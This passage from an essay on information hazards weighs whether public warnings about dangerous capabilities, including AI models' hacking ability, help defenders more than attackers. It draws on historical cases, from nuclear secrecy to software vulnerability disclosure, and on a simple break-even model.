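Such evidence is rare because attackers seldom explain in writing where they got an idea. Zawahiri did so at the time, in a private message to a colleague, and he had no obvious reason to credit the Americans falsely. The message is good evidence that public expressions of fear reached al-Qaeda's leaders, and that at least one of them treated the fear as a recommendation. This is enough to show that bare warnings can inform attackers.

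It is much weaker evidence about how much the warnings changed. Zawahiri was trying to win Atif's support, and "our enemies are afraid of this" would be a persuasive argument however he first came to the subject. He was a doctor who read widely, and he might have found the idea in a library a year later anyway. Leitenberg himself dates the start of al-Qaeda's anthrax effort to 1997, so it could have begun before Cohen went on television.

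The message also doesn't show how often this happens. It became famous because a journalist happened to buy the computer it was stored on. Groups that ignored the same warnings left no memos about it, and neither did groups that gave up because someone had heeded a warning and locked a laboratory. Estimating the net effect of warnings would require counting these cases too. Al-Qaeda's programme therefore shows only that this can happen, and measuring how often it does requires studying crimes that are common enough to count.

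### Stolen cars and poisoned capsules

Car theft is such a crime. Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without an electronic immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. Nearly every other manufacturer fitted one as standard. Thieves in Milwaukee worked out how to exploit this, and videos of their method spread on YouTube and TikTok in 2021 and 2022. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses American insurers' claims, found that theft claims for the two brands rose more than tenfold between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2023.

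The videos cannot explain the whole increase. Thefts in Milwaukee were climbing before most of the country had seen any video, so the technique was also spreading by word of mouth, and car theft in general rose during the pandemic. But claims rose far more for these two brands than for other makes, which a general rise in car theft would not explain. An increase this large is hard to explain without the publicity.

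The publicity also forced the companies to offer a repair. In February 2023 they released free software that keeps the engine from starting unless the key is in the ignition. About eight million cars were eligible, but owners had to bring them in for the update, so protection spread slowly, while anyone could watch the videos immediately. In 2024 the Institute reported that cars with the new software had less than half as many theft claims as similar cars without it. Vandalism claims for the updated cars went up, presumably because thieves broke in before discovering that the car would not start.

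Product tampering followed a similar course four decades earlier. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that somebody had poisoned. The authorities had to publicise the deaths at once because other people had the same capsules at home. In the following month, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 270 reports of suspected tampering around the country and considered 36 of them genuine.

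The gap between those two figures suggests that reports are an unreliable measure of crime. Frightened customers look harder at their medicine and report things they would once have ignored, so reports can rise when crimes have not. Still, thirty-six genuine cases in a month suggests that many people had picked up the idea. Some picked it up much later. In 1986 Stella Nickell, a woman in Washington State, poisoned her husband with painkiller capsules. She also put poisoned packets in shops to make his death look like the work of a random killer, and one of them killed a stranger.

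Defenders moved quickly. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Tylenol, recalled about 31 million bottles and had the drug back on sale in sealed packaging before the end of the year. The FDA required tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter medicines, and in 1983 Congress made tampering a federal crime. After another death in 1986, the company stopped selling Tylenol in pull-apart capsules. The seals let customers see signs of tampering, though they do not make it impossible, and they have protected people ever since, even from tamperers who had never heard of the Chicago poisonings.

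The car videos and the Tylenol deaths both gave attackers more than a bare warning would. The videos taught a method and showed teenagers succeeding with it, so a viewer got all four steps in a minute or two. The Tylenol deaths resulted from a real attack, which proved that the idea worked and made the approach fairly obvious. A statement that a capability exists should normally produce a smaller increase than either case did, because it leaves the attacker with more to do.

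A warning that reveals only that an attack is possible helps attackers less when the remaining steps are hard. If the manufacturers had announced only that thieves could start certain car models without a key, a curious teenager with access to one of the cars could probably have discovered the rest in an afternoon. Zawahiri had been told that germs make devastating weapons, but after two years he still had none. The same kind of warning is much more dangerous when attackers can easily get the means to act on it, as they can once a capable AI model is free to download.

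### When physicists stopped publishing

Staying silent about a dangerous capability avoids advertising it, as long as nobody notices the silence. The physicists who tried to keep nuclear fission research from Nazi Germany found it difficult to hide their silence.

Scientists learned in January 1939 that a uranium nucleus can split in two. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that this might lead to a bomb and asked colleagues in several countries to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined, and that April it published evidence that each split releases several neutrons, which could split more nuclei. Within days Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, two chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German military about the possibility of a new explosive. They had learned of both discoveries through open publication, and one laboratory's refusal had been enough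 to defeat Szilard's plan.

The Americans tried again in 1940, once Europe was at war. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged for scientific journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them, and authors whose work looked sensitive agreed to wait. Szilard had already persuaded Enrico Fermi to hold back a measurement indicating that graphite, a cheap material, would work in a reactor. German physicists made a faulty measurement of their own and settled on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians dispute how much this set back the German project, which had many other troubles. Silence still plausibly helped, because the Germans knew that a reactor was worth building but lacked a fact about how to build one.

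Silence about the whole subject was easier to detect. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had published a discovery about uranium in an American journal in 1940. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, he went to the university library there to look for responses. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and that the United States was trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

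How much Flerov could infer from the silence depended on how likely it was with and without an American bomb project. Suppose he began with a 10% belief that there was a project, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the chance of silence was 90% with a project and 5% without one, the silence was 18 times likelier with a project. The odds would become 18 to 9, and his belief would rise to 67%. But physicists also stop publishing when a war moves them to radar work. If that raised the chance of silence without a project to 30%, the silence would be only three times likelier with a project, and his belief would rise only to 25%.

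Silence therefore reveals the most when it is sudden, confined to one subject, and hard to explain otherwise. A company that had published hacking scores for all its models and then stopped would give observers reason to draw the same conclusion as Flerov, while a company that had never published them would reveal little by withholding the next set. Anyone who expects to need secrecy later has to prepare early, by routinely publishing less or by having an ordinary explanation ready.

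It is uncertain how much Flerov's letter influenced Stalin. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet spies in Britain had already sent home the findings of a British committee that judged a uranium bomb feasible. The Soviet government in September 1942 ordered work on uranium to resume, and it would probably have done so without the letter. Still, Flerov's reasoning was correct, and it required only access to a library.

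### What the Smyth Report gave away

The United States reversed its policy in August 1945. On August 12, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government released a history of the bomb project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a physicist at Princeton. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had approved it because he expected thousands of scientists to start talking now that the bomb was public, and he wanted to make clear what they could discuss. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens would have to decide what to do about the weapon and needed information to decide well. He described the physics and the main ways of producing the explosive material, but left out how the bomb worked.

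Critics thought Groves had helped the Soviet Union by releasing the Smyth Report. The Americans had pursued several methods at enormous cost without knowing which would succeed, and the report showed which ones had. Knowing this saves a follower from trying methods that fail, even if he learns none of the engineering. The Soviet authorities evidently found the report useful, since they had it translated and printed about 30,000 copies.

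The defence of publishing the Smyth report is that Moscow already had better information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who spied for the Soviet Union, had handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the first test, while the Smyth report was only an outline. But the few Soviet officials who saw the stolen documents could not show them to most of the engineers who had to build the factories. They could give the published report to everyone, and also use it to check what their spies had told them. The report may therefore have contained almost nothing new to the Soviet leadership and still have saved their engineers some time.

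An early printing reportedly mentioned a problem that had disrupted the American reactors, and a later edition left the remark out. Soviet readers who compared the two are said to have noticed the deletion and, as in Flerov's story, the omission suggested to them that the subject was important.

Nobody has convincingly estimated how many months the Smyth Report saved the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949. Soviet spies, Soviet physicists and captured German uranium all contributed to that bomb. The most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb could work, was public before the report appeared. Until August 1945, a government considering a bomb project had to accept that it might spend a fortune and get nothing. The bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt for every government, and censorship could not have kept the bombing secret.

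## When a warning does more good than harm

The same warning can give a hospital four months to prepare and give a criminal group the idea for its next crime, so its value depends on which effect is larger. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks this question into parts. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI and its critics had both borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI was similar enough for those arguments to apply, so they listed the conditions that make openness work for software and asked whether AI research meets them.

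Their framework covers only deliberate harm from published research. It leaves out accidents and the benefits of publishing that are unrelated to security, such as faster science. Publishing research could therefore make misuse worse and still be worthwhile overall.

### What attackers gain

Publication doesn't help an attacker who would have got the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it himself or by hearing it from another attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. They warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A government's propaganda agency may employ people who can build a text generator without help, but most fraudsters don't. The content of the publication also matters, because many groups can rebuild a model from a paper that describes it, though few could have had the original idea.

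A publication helps an attacker who lacks the knowledge only if he comes across it, understands it, and can supply whatever it leaves out, which may be nothing or may be a laboratory and a staff of experts. Even work meant for defenders can help him. For example, he can use a program that detects machine-written text to train a text generator to evade it.

Publication helps attackers of moderate ability most, because less capable attackers cannot use the knowledge and more capable ones would probably have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". If only a handful of scientists in the world could have made the discovery, the zone includes nearly every skilled attacker. Publishing ready-made attack code widens it to include teenagers who can run a program but could not write one.

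### What defenders gain

Defenders might also have learned of a danger without the warning. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish publications that help find a solution from those that warn of a problem. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders do not know which one to worry about, but redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers, so they may often know of a danger before anyone publishes a warning.

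If defenders did not already know about the danger, the value of a warning depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether they can find one, and how hard it is to deploy widely. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and owners would have had to change the locks by hand in every building. Nuclear weapons are a worse case because there is no adequate defence to deploy, so a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb without helping anyone protect against one.

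Shevlane and Dafoe thought many forms of AI misuse would be hard to defend against because they exploit social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that. A program that detected fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe also criticised the idea that researchers could simply "warn society" about machine-written text, because constant suspicion is a burden and can make people distrust true information.

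They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this judgement on their framework, not on measurements. Their conclusion also fits some AI capabilities better than others. A model that breaks into browsers exploits software flaws, which maintainers can often fix within weeks, so a warning about it may do more good than a warning about synthetic voices.

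### Two earlier models of openness

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Peter Swire (2001), a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, asked why soldiers prize secrecy while many programmers say there is no security through obscurity. He compared a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but his friends will learn to walk around it. Attackers can probe a firewall or a popular program repeatedly with little effort, so they soon find its hidden defences. Secrecy works better when an attacker gets only one try, or when the defender can keep changing the defences.

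Swire's later model sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Publishing the code of open-source software mainly helps defenders, while publishing a military base's defences mainly helps attackers. Information already in the public domain does little for either side. Most public warnings about dangerous capabilities fall into the category Swire called information sharing, which helps both sides. Someone has to weigh the two effects in these cases, but Swire ranked them only as high or low, without numbers, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) observed.

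He did say that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when nobody has the authority to order them to act. An army can send a secret instruction to every base, but nobody can send one to all the hospitals, schools and small firms that criminals might attack with an AI model's help.

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when a government should release information that terrorists could use. In one of its models, the government and the terrorists are both searching for weaknesses, and general information, such as data on power lines, speeds up both searches. The terrorists may find a better target if they keep looking, but the government will have fixed more weaknesses in the meantime. If the government searches much faster, the terrorists do best to attack early, and they will rarely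 hit anything valuable. If the terrorists search much faster, releasing information only makes things worse.

The American system for checking foreign visitors' fingerprints shows how defenders can fix a weakness before attackers exploit it. Two outside researchers, using published data on fingerprint readers, found that a terrorist could improve his chances of getting through by making his prints harder to read. They also found that scanning more fingers from people with poor prints would improve the system, even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked. The government was adopting a version of this remedy.

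Shapiro and Siegel favour openness about a weakness the government already knows of at a particular site if terrorists probably know of it too and publicity would greatly improve the defence. Anyone can see the hazard labels on rail cars full of chemicals, so terrorists would learn little from a public report on the danger, and it may push the owners to act. But if airport scanners routinely missed one kind of explosive, terrorists would struggle to discover this, so the government should keep quiet. The case for openness strengthens as defenders get more money, because better information helps them spend it well.

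Shapiro and Siegel expected governments to win most such races because they can draw on far more analysts than a terrorist group can. This is less certain now that a small group can use a capable AI model to help it search. *Protecting Sensitive Information* is less optimistic about openness in general, and argues that researchers should voluntarily show more restraint in publishing studies that identify weaknesses or imagine creative attacks. Shapiro and Siegel's conditions support such restraint when a weakness is obscure and nobody has a good remedy.

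The people who decide whether to disclose also have interests of their own. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 53% thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness that somebody then attacked. Officials may therefore keep quiet even when a warning would make the public safer. A company may favor disclosure if it brings in customers. Swire later treated this competitive motive separately from the effect on security, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*.

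### When the warning gives no method

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about publishing research papers, code and trained models. Telling the public only that a capability exists, and how strong it is, helps both attackers and defenders much less.

| Factor | Published research | Bare warning |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have known anyway? | Depends on whether they could discover the method | Depends on whether they had noticed the idea and thought it worth trying |
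| Can attackers understand it? | Often only with training | Almost anyone can |
| Is it enough for an attack? | Sometimes | No, because they still need the means |
| Would defenders have known anyway? | Depends on whether they could find the weakness or the remedy | Depends on whether they already expected the danger |
| Can defenders use it? | They may be able to repair a particular weakness | They can prepare generally, or start looking for the weakness |
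| Does a remedy exist, and what does it cost to spread? | Depends on the technology | The same |

A warning without technical details would reach more potential attackers than a technical paper, since nobody needs training to understand that a new model can hack hospitals. It could influence groups that are able to obtain the means but had not thought of trying, or had dismissed the idea. There may be few such groups until the means become cheap.

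The factors that determine whether defenders can protect themselves barely depend on how much technical detail a warning gives. Owners who need five years to replace vulnerable equipment will need that long whether they learn of the danger from a technical paper or a press release. Even a warning without technical details can therefore do more harm than good if defenders can do little in response.

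### How much attempts may rise

A simple model shows how much attention hazard a warning can cause before it does more harm than good. The model is not taken from any of these works, and its numbers are invented. Let A be the number of attempted attacks using the capability, u the share of targets still unprotected, and h the average harm from a successful attack. If attackers choose targets at random and succeed only against unprotected ones, the expected loss is A × u × h.

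A warning changes A and u. Write A₀ and u₀ for their values without the warning, and A₁ and u₁ for their values with it. If h stays the same, the warning reduces the expected loss when

A₁ / A₀ < u₀ / u₁.

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, the factor by which attempts can rise before the warning does more harm than good. If a warning prompts defenders to reduce the unprotected share from 60% to 20%, the ratio is 3, so attempts can triple before the warning does net harm. If the share falls only from 95% to 90%, the ratio is about 1.056, so the warning does net harm if attempts rise by more than about 5.6%.

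If attackers already knew everything in the warning, it does not increase attempts, so any improvement in defence makes it worthwhile. The warning is harmful if it increases attempts and defenders either already knew everything in it or cannot act on it, because the ratio is then 1.

The break-even ratio depends heavily on how fast defenders protect targets. If they protect half of the remaining targets every m months, as in the earlier calculation of how much protection a buffer provides, a warning that gives them d extra months has a break-even ratio of 2^(d/m).

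| Time to protect half the targets | Permitted rise in attempts with 2 extra months | With 4 extra months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 300% | 1,500% |
| 12 months | 12% | 26% |
| 60 months | 2.3% | 4.7% |

Nobody can measure beforehand how many attackers a warning will attract, but the ratio shows how large the increase would have to be for the warning to do more harm than good. For software that updates itself, attempts would have to multiply several times over. For equipment that owners must replace, a few new attackers could be enough. Attackers should be weighted by how likely they are to succeed. If each newcomer is a tenth as likely as an established group to succeed against an unprotected target, ten newcomers add as much expected harm as one established group.

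### Where the simple model can mislead

The average harm per attack can obscure the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose that a warning halves the expected loss from ordinary attacks, from $60 million to $30 million, but also persuades one group to try something with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. That attempt adds $100 million to the expected loss, more than the $30 million reduction, so the warning does more harm than good. This is why people who worry about engineered pandemics care so much about a few additional attackers.

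Defenders can also reduce the harm each attack does. If a warning reduces the unprotected share only from 95% to 90% but prompts hospitals to arrange backup systems that halve the damage, the break-even ratio rises from 1.056 to 2.1. A warning that would hardly be worth giving for prevention alone can therefore be justified if it leads defenders to prepare for recovery.

Timing also matters, because a warning may prompt attackers to strike before defenders are ready. Suppose the unprotected share of targets falls from 60% to 20% and attempts rise from 100 to 150, a ratio of 1.5, which is well below the break-even ratio of 3. If all the attacks came after defenders had finished, successes would fall from 60 to 30. But if half came while 60% of targets were still unprotected, there would be 60 successes, as many as without the warning. If more than half came that early, the warning would do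 harm.

Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra found that attacks start sooner but also end sooner when researchers publish software flaws immediately. Their study, described in LSE Business Review, used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms to compare these flaws with ones that researchers first reported privately. The total number of attacks was about the same either way, and they took the earlier end as a sign that defenders had also acted faster. However, the 2015 journal article *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* also reports that attacks reached more of the potential targets after immediate publication, so the similar totals do not settle which policy is safer.

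A bare warning should cause less of a rush among attackers when only the developer has the capability, because they cannot use it. They could still hurry to steal the model or get around its safeguards. The risk is greater when the capability is already widely available and the warning draws attention to it.

Attackers may also look for targets that remain unprotected. Imagine 1,000 hospitals and 60 attackers, each of whom attacks one hospital and can easily tell which ones are vulnerable. Reducing the unprotected share from 60% to 20% still leaves 200 vulnerable hospitals, so all 60 attacks succeed as before. The break-even ratio is then 1, and even one more attacker makes things worse. In practice, searching takes effort, so the ratio will often be between 1 and 3.

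In Shapiro and Siegel's model with several targets, if publicity leads to better protection at the terrorists' favourite site, they may attack their second choice instead. This is still an improvement if the second site matters less to the public, but the government might prefer to say nothing if it matters more. Similarly, a warning about attacks on banks could lead criminals to attack hospitals instead, so defenders need to track where attacks happen as well as how many there are.

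### One decision or a rule for the whole field

A developer may reason that a rival will soon reveal the same capability, so its own announcement can do little harm. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose five laboratories have the same dangerous result and each publishes because it expects the others to. Attackers get the result, although all five laboratories might have preferred that nobody publish. Whether attackers would discover the result for themselves is still relevant to the decision.

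Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to consider where a line of work is leading. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, one objection was that its text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda. By the time the two wrote their paper, later models had already begun to overcome this weakness. A warning about a model that is poor at hacking may likewise draw attackers to its much better successors, though it also gives defenders longer to prepare for them.

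Judging a rule for the whole field makes most sense when developers can agree on one. Without an agreement, a company that stays silent may only delay the news. If a rival is going to reveal the capability in four months, silence keeps the idea from some attackers for four months at most, and any defenders who had not foreseen the danger lose the same four months of preparation. Silence is a poor choice if most of those defenders could have protected themselves in that time, but it may be a good one if they would have needed years.

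## Software flaws: the best-measured case

Judging whether a warning did more good than harm requires knowing how many attacks it caused and how much faster it made defenders act. Both numbers are guesses for most technologies, but researchers have measured them, if imperfectly, for software flaws, because people disclose thousands of flaws every year. The customs for disclosing them grew out of an argument that began with locks.

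### From lock-picking to deadlines

In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American lock salesman, came to London for the Great Exhibition and opened two locks that their makers had advertised as unpickable. The Chubb detector lock took him about 25 minutes. The Bramah lock, which had stood in a Piccadilly shop window for decades with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it, took him 51 hours over 16 days. Critics complained that he was teaching burglars. An 1853 treatise based on his work argued that burglars already knew far more about bad locks than honest people did, and that honest people needed the knowledge to protect themselves. Hobbs was also selling a rival lock, but Chubb and Bramah both improved their designs.

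Programmers took up the argument in the 1990s. After a self-copying program disabled a large part of the early internet in 1988, the American government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC, to collect reports of flaws. CERT/CC passed the reports to the software's makers and usually told the public only when a patch was ready. Makers had little reason to hurry, and some flaws went unpatched for months or years. In 1993 the programmer Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list on which anyone could publish a flaw in full, often with working attack code. Supporters called this practice full disclosure. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy" in 2001, after a series of worms had exploited flaws that researchers had described in detail.

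Most researchers settled on a compromise, coordinated disclosure with a deadline. They tell the maker first, and publish after an agreed time even if the maker has done nothing. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has allowed 90 days since 2014. In July 2025 it added the nearest thing in software to a bare warning. About a week after reporting a flaw to the maker, it now announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details.

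### Whether publicity speeds repairs

The case for a deadline depends on makers working faster when a flaw is public. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two co-authors tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. If that likelihood stayed constant over time, a patch that typically took 100 days would take about 40. Researchers may prefer to publish flaws that are easy to fix, which could explain some of the difference.

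Publicity also informs attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured this effect in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* using 14 honeypots, which are computers set up only to be attacked. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit them during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. During the study, some secret flaws became public and makers patched others, so the researchers could see how attacks changed.

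In their simplest comparison, Arora and colleagues estimated that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per day on each computer. This figure appears to contain a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published flaws without a patch fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the calculation treats the change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign lowers the average effect to about 0.25. Arora and colleagues put more trust in a second method, which compares each flaw with itself over time and gives an increase of 0.11 attacks a day.

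By the same method, attacks rose by another 0.17 a day once a patch was available. A patch can help attackers because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. When a maker published a flaw and its patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days for flaws published without a patch. But when the researchers also allowed for the time since publication, patching a known flaw greatly reduced attacks. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few popular ones could have strongly affected the results. The study supports the view that publication brings more attacks, but does not give a reliable figure for the increase. The later *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* also supports that view, as it found a higher risk of a first attack after full disclosure.

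Arora and colleagues also explained why attacks might eventually fall. Suppose an attacker can try κ computers, gains ρ from each success, pays c for each attempt and must first spend C₀ on a working exploit. If a share v of computers is vulnerable, attacking pays only when

C₀ < κ(ρv − c).

Suppose an exploit costs $20,000, the attacker can try it on 10,000 computers at no further cost, and each success brings in $10. If 60% of the computers are vulnerable, he takes in $60,000. If only 10% are, he takes in $10,000, which is less than the exploit cost, so he would do better not to start. Patching therefore makes attacks fail and can also discourage people from attempting them. The simple break-even calculation leaves out this second benefit.

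### Attacks before and after disclosure

Honeypots rarely catch attacks on secret flaws, known as zero-day attacks, because skilled attackers save those for chosen victims. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) looked for zero-day attacks in the security company Symantec's records of programs downloaded on 11 million customers' computers. Bilge and Dumitras identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched the older records to see whether the same files had appeared before anyone disclosed the flaw.

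"Before We Knew It" (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret before public disclosure. Security analysts had not previously known about the secret attacks on 11 of them. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the flaws they had reached fewer than 1,000 machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw.

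To offset a 1,000-fold increase in attacks, defenders would have to reduce the unprotected share from 100% to 0.1%, which is more than they could hope for. But the figures exaggerate the effect of disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards. Many flaws had affected only one or two machines before disclosure, so even a modest number of later attacks was a huge multiple. The attacks also differed in kind. A spy who uses a secret flaw against a few chosen companies may do each of them far more damage than a common virus does to a household computer.

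The 312 days matter at least as much, because for most of a year the victims had no patch and their antivirus software did not recognise the attack. If researchers had stayed silent, these attackers would have carried on undisturbed. The study could not measure how often this happens, because its method missed 24 of the 31 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had found over the same years, mostly ones whose attack files changed constantly or were not programs.

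Attackers sometimes respond before disclosure as well. In 2011 a group with a secret flaw sent the exploit to 15 organisations, including the security company RSA, in the two weeks before the flaw became public. If attackers can foresee a disclosure deadline, they may therefore carry out some attacks sooner. But once the flaw is public and makers have patched it, the exploit is worth much less.

### How fast attackers and defenders move now

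These studies describe a period when attackers exploited flaws more slowly. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, now estimates the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw at minus seven days. Attackers therefore routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, according to Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

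The average can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. For example, if they exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would also be minus seven days. The number of zero-day flaws in use has barely changed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 that Google had seen over the previous four years. The average has probably fallen in part because attackers now exploit published flaws sooner.

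Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) supports this explanation. Rapid7, a security company, found that the median time for a newly published flaw to enter the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use fell from 8.5 days to 5. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Attackers still exploited only a small share of disclosed flaws, though that share had risen over four years from less than 0.1% to 0.8%.

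Defenders have become slower to repair known flaws. Verizon, an American telecoms company, studied more than 13,000 organisations for its annual data breach report, partly using records from the security company Qualys. These organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38%, CyberScoop reported. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, published by Qualys, Abbasi (2026) writes that Verizon's researchers compared the situation to a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

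| Measure | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to exploitation (Help Net Security) | −1 day | −7 days |
| Zero-day flaws in use (Charrier and colleagues) | 78 | 90 |
| Median time from publication to CISA's catalogue (Rapid7) | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Median time for an organisation to patch a flaw in the catalogue fully (CyberScoop) | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of catalogue flaws fully patched (CyberScoop) | 38% | 26% |

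The last three rows allow a rough estimate of how many organisations have patched by the time a typical flaw enters the catalogue. If half of organisations patch within 43 days and the rest follow at the same rate, about 8% have patched after five days. The previous year's figures give about 17%. The true shares may be lower, because many organisations never finish patching. The estimate also combines times with different starting points, since Rapid7 counts from publication and Verizon from the day an organisation detects the flaw on its own systems.

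The evidence for 2025 does not support blaming AI for the rise in exploitation. Verizon's researchers attributed the rise more to organisations' inability to keep up with patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Kutscher likewise did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. However, Verizon (2026) noted that its data predate the latest advances in AI models, so the data cannot show the effects of those models.

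The old trade-off between disclosure and secrecy now holds only in part. Publicity still gives makers a reason to write patches, but secrecy protects less than it used to because attackers often know about the flaw already. Disclosure with a deadline remains a good policy for a browser that updates itself within days. But if an organisation takes six weeks to install a patch, the patch's release alerts attackers to the flaw, and they will often exploit it before the organisation has installed the fix. Keeping the flaw secret would not protect such an organisation for long, so it gains more from patching faster or keeping vulnerable machines off the internet than from a change in what researchers publish.

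### A tool called SATAN

Researchers who think their warnings are being ignored sometimes demonstrate the danger publicly. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema announced SATAN months before they released it in April 1995. The free program searched a network for about ten well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Newspapers printed comparisons of the release to handing out guns, security centres issued advisories, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics. Programmers also wrote tools that alerted administrators when somebody scanned their network with SATAN.

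No response team reported the wave of break-ins that people had feared. Attackers had been exchanging scanning programs like SATAN for years, so they learned little from it. Administrators had the most to gain, because many had never tested their own networks. But nobody was counting attacks reliably in 1995, and victims often failed to notice them, so a modest increase could have gone undetected.

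The publicity also did not make most sites safe. Late in 1996 Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and found serious weaknesses in roughly 60% of them. Hardly any of the sites' owners noticed the survey. Anyone could use SATAN to find known weaknesses, but each administrator still had to run it, understand the results and make the repairs.

### Firesheep and the encrypted web

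Eric Butler, a programmer in Seattle, had a more specific target, the many websites that in 2010 encrypted a user's password at login but nothing after that. After login, these sites sent the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that identified the user on every later page. Anyone on the same open wireless network could copy the cookie and use the account. Security researchers had demonstrated this years earlier. Encrypting every page would have prevented it, but the websites considered that slow or expensive.

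That October, Butler released Firesheep, a browser extension that showed the accounts of people nearby and let the user open any of them with a click. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in about a day. Facebook offered encryption for all its pages in January 2011 and Twitter followed in March, but Facebook did not turn it on for everyone by default until 2013. In the meantime, anyone in a café could use the tool, and nobody knows how many accounts people hijacked with it.

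Firesheep's pressure worked because a few companies could protect hundreds of millions of users by changing their own servers. It did less to spread encryption across the rest of the web. Only about half of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted by early 2017, and much of that progress was due to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance and the arrival of free encryption certificates in 2015. Butler probably sped up a change that was coming anyway, but in a way that harmed users who had never heard of the problem.

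### The Jeep on the motorway

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek found a way to reach a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system's mobile connection and from there send commands to the brakes, steering and transmission. About nine months before going public, they privately told the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler. The company released a patch on July 16, 2015, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer, and few would have known why they needed it.

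Five days later *Wired* magazine published an account by Andy Greenberg, who had been driving a Jeep near St Louis when the two men disabled its accelerator from a laptop miles away. Within the week Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Sprint, the mobile operator that connected the cars, also blocked the route the researchers had used, which protected owners who ignored the recall. The researchers published most of their method that August but left out the step that rewrote the software on one of the car's chips, and no criminal is known to have used the attack.

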